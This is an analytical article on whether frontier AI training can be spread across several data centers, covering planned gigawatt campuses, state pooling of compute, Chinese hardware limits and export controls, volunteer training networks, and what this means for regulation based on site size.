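In 2025 Epoch AI predicted that companies would build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and would spread clusters over several locations when they needed more than 10 gigawatts. It left the range between those sizes rather vague. Current plans mostly fall in that range:

| Data center | Planned computing power supply | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
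| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

Companies are clearly still building larger campuses, as Epoch AI expected, and have gone beyond a gigawatt. But all five together would have only 9.1 gigawatts. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, a single site would reach 10 gigawatts in about August 2029. The plans in the table are already behind the trend, which would put the record at about 3.6 gigawatts in spring 2028. (The developer Crusoe says its Wyoming campus could eventually grow to 10 gigawatts.)

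The largest training runs may not need several sites in the near future. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* projected that the largest run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The QTS data center in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, is due to have 3.5 million in November 2027, and Meta's Hyperion is due to have 3.7 million in January 2028, so either could hold the whole run.

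Linking sites offers a temporary advantage in scale. Epoch AI expects no data center to have meaningfully more computing power than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027, so a company that wants a much larger training run before then will have to combine sites.

Microsoft linked its Fairwater locations when both were far smaller than 10 gigawatts, which was earlier than the forecast suggested. In June 2026, however, Epoch AI still described clusters that join several campuses as uncommon and demonstrated only below frontier scale. The forecast therefore looks right that companies would continue to prefer large campuses, but its 10-gigawatt threshold was probably too high for when they would start preparing to link them.

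### A state that pools companies' sites

A government could assemble much more compute than any one developer. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is about 14.3 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in the later count. Even with a penalty of 1.5, the American government would need about 12% of those 14.3 million to match Colossus 2.

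Much of this capacity is outside the frontier labs, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The five developers in the table above used about 30% of the world's compute in December 2025. Taking the rest would still disrupt cloud customers and ordinary products, so a government would need strong reasons and probably new legal powers.

Pooling would also be harder than linking one company's sites. The five companies use different chips and software, and some of the chips are in data centers too small to be efficient learners. Google has trained a model on two types of its own TPU, but that is weak evidence that a single run could easily combine TPUs with NVIDIA's and Amazon's chips. A state that wanted this option in a crisis would have to test it beforehand.

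China has more experience of coordinating data centers nationally but far less advanced hardware. Its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" program aimed to expand national computing capacity. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 633 hyperscale and large data centers in China in 2023, though most of them weren't necessarily suitable for AI. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the vendor Introl, repeats an unverified claim that a Chinese network across 40 cities achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. Even a perfectly efficient network wouldn't increase the number of chips available.

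### A laggard with older or weaker chips

Spreading training across data centers lets a project that is behind use whatever chips it has, wherever they are. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind and Meta are researching low-communication methods partly to reuse older hardware.

Weaker chips still need more power and money for the same computation. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about 7% of Colossus 2's compute for 18% of its power. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, Horinger cost about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with a projected $32,000 for Colossus 2 when complete.

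If the penalty were 1.5, China would need about 20 sites like Horinger to match Colossus 2 today. Together they would use 3.5 gigawatts and cost about $130 billion. Twenty separate learners could easily have a penalty above 1.5, so the owner would probably have to group some of the sites.

The gap may widen. Epoch AI projects 141,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger in early 2028, less than 4% of what Hyperion should have by then. High-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, is scarce. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of it as China could supply in 2028, Huawei's output would be only about 11% of NVIDIA's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Developers can train on these chips, but at extra cost.

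Access to foreign chips would change the comparison much more than a better training method. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a scenario in which the United States exports three million of NVIDIA's H200 chips to China in 2026. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so with a penalty of 1.5, a run on all of them would be equivalent to one on 2 million H100s, almost twice Colossus 2. Kryś and colleagues also conclude that export controls remain relevant, because low-communication training changes how developers can use chips but doesn't reduce the number they need. They expect the largest companies to adopt any useful new method quickly, which would limit a laggard's gain from inventing one.

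### Volunteer networks

Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized training projects had grown 600,000-fold in computation since 2020, from a tiny base. That is about 20-fold a year, compared with five-fold for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralized projects would catch up in about five and a half years, but their growth seems to have slowed. Covenant-72B, which finished by March 2026, used about eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, which finished in November 2024. That is only about five-fold a year. At that rate the gap wouldn't close, though two runs are too few to establish a reliable trend.

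The gap is also larger than Epoch AI's estimate suggests. Epoch estimated that Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 1/300 of the speed of the largest data centers in late 2025. At that speed the run would have taken less than a week, but its batch size and the length of its rounds imply that it took about 80 days. That works out to 7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, roughly 1/4,000 of the speed of those data centers. Epoch's figure may be higher because it used the chips' peak speed or included machines that weren't contributing to the run.

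Folding@home, an older network that simulated proteins on people's computers, gives some idea of how much computing power volunteers might contribute. It peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A training network that fast could do about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly 1/25 of the number used to train Grok 4. Kryś and colleagues caution that protein simulation and AI training use computers very differently, so the real figure would probably be lower.

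Bitcoin is a more ambitious comparison because it pays the people who supply the machines. Epoch AI values Bitcoin's mining equipment at about $30 billion, enough to pay for roughly a gigawatt of AI data centers and a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. The comparison is only about money, since Bitcoin's specialized chips can't train AI models. A training network would have to offer rewards that attracted the same investment in AI chips.

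Even then, a network of thousands of small learners would lose much of that computation. Epoch AI's rough sixfold penalty for 10,000 learners would reduce the effective total to 5 × 10²⁶, the same as Grok 4, released in 2025. Epoch AI concludes that decentralized networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but probably won't reach the frontier this decade. An owner of large sites therefore has little reason to fear losing its scale advantage to volunteers, although they could still train useful models behind the frontier.

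### Rules that depend on large, visible sites

Many proposals for regulating AI rely on governments finding frontier training runs by looking for enormous data centers. Spreading a run across several sites doesn't make it much harder to find, because only about a dozen companies own enough data centers for one, and governments can track their chip purchases and fiber construction, as Transformer explains. But a rule that applies only above a certain site size could miss a run spread over eight smaller sites, so regulators would need to count the computation in the whole run. Kryś and colleagues warn that a developer could also hide a run by renting smaller clusters from several cloud companies, which might not notice unless they shared information about their customers. Low-communication training makes this easier. Satellite images alone can't solve the problem, since the 86 sites that Epoch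 AI tracked in September 2026 held only about 44% of the world's AI compute. Volunteer networks are even harder to regulate through data centers, so such rules may not cover models small enough for volunteers to train. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out and could let volunteers train larger models.
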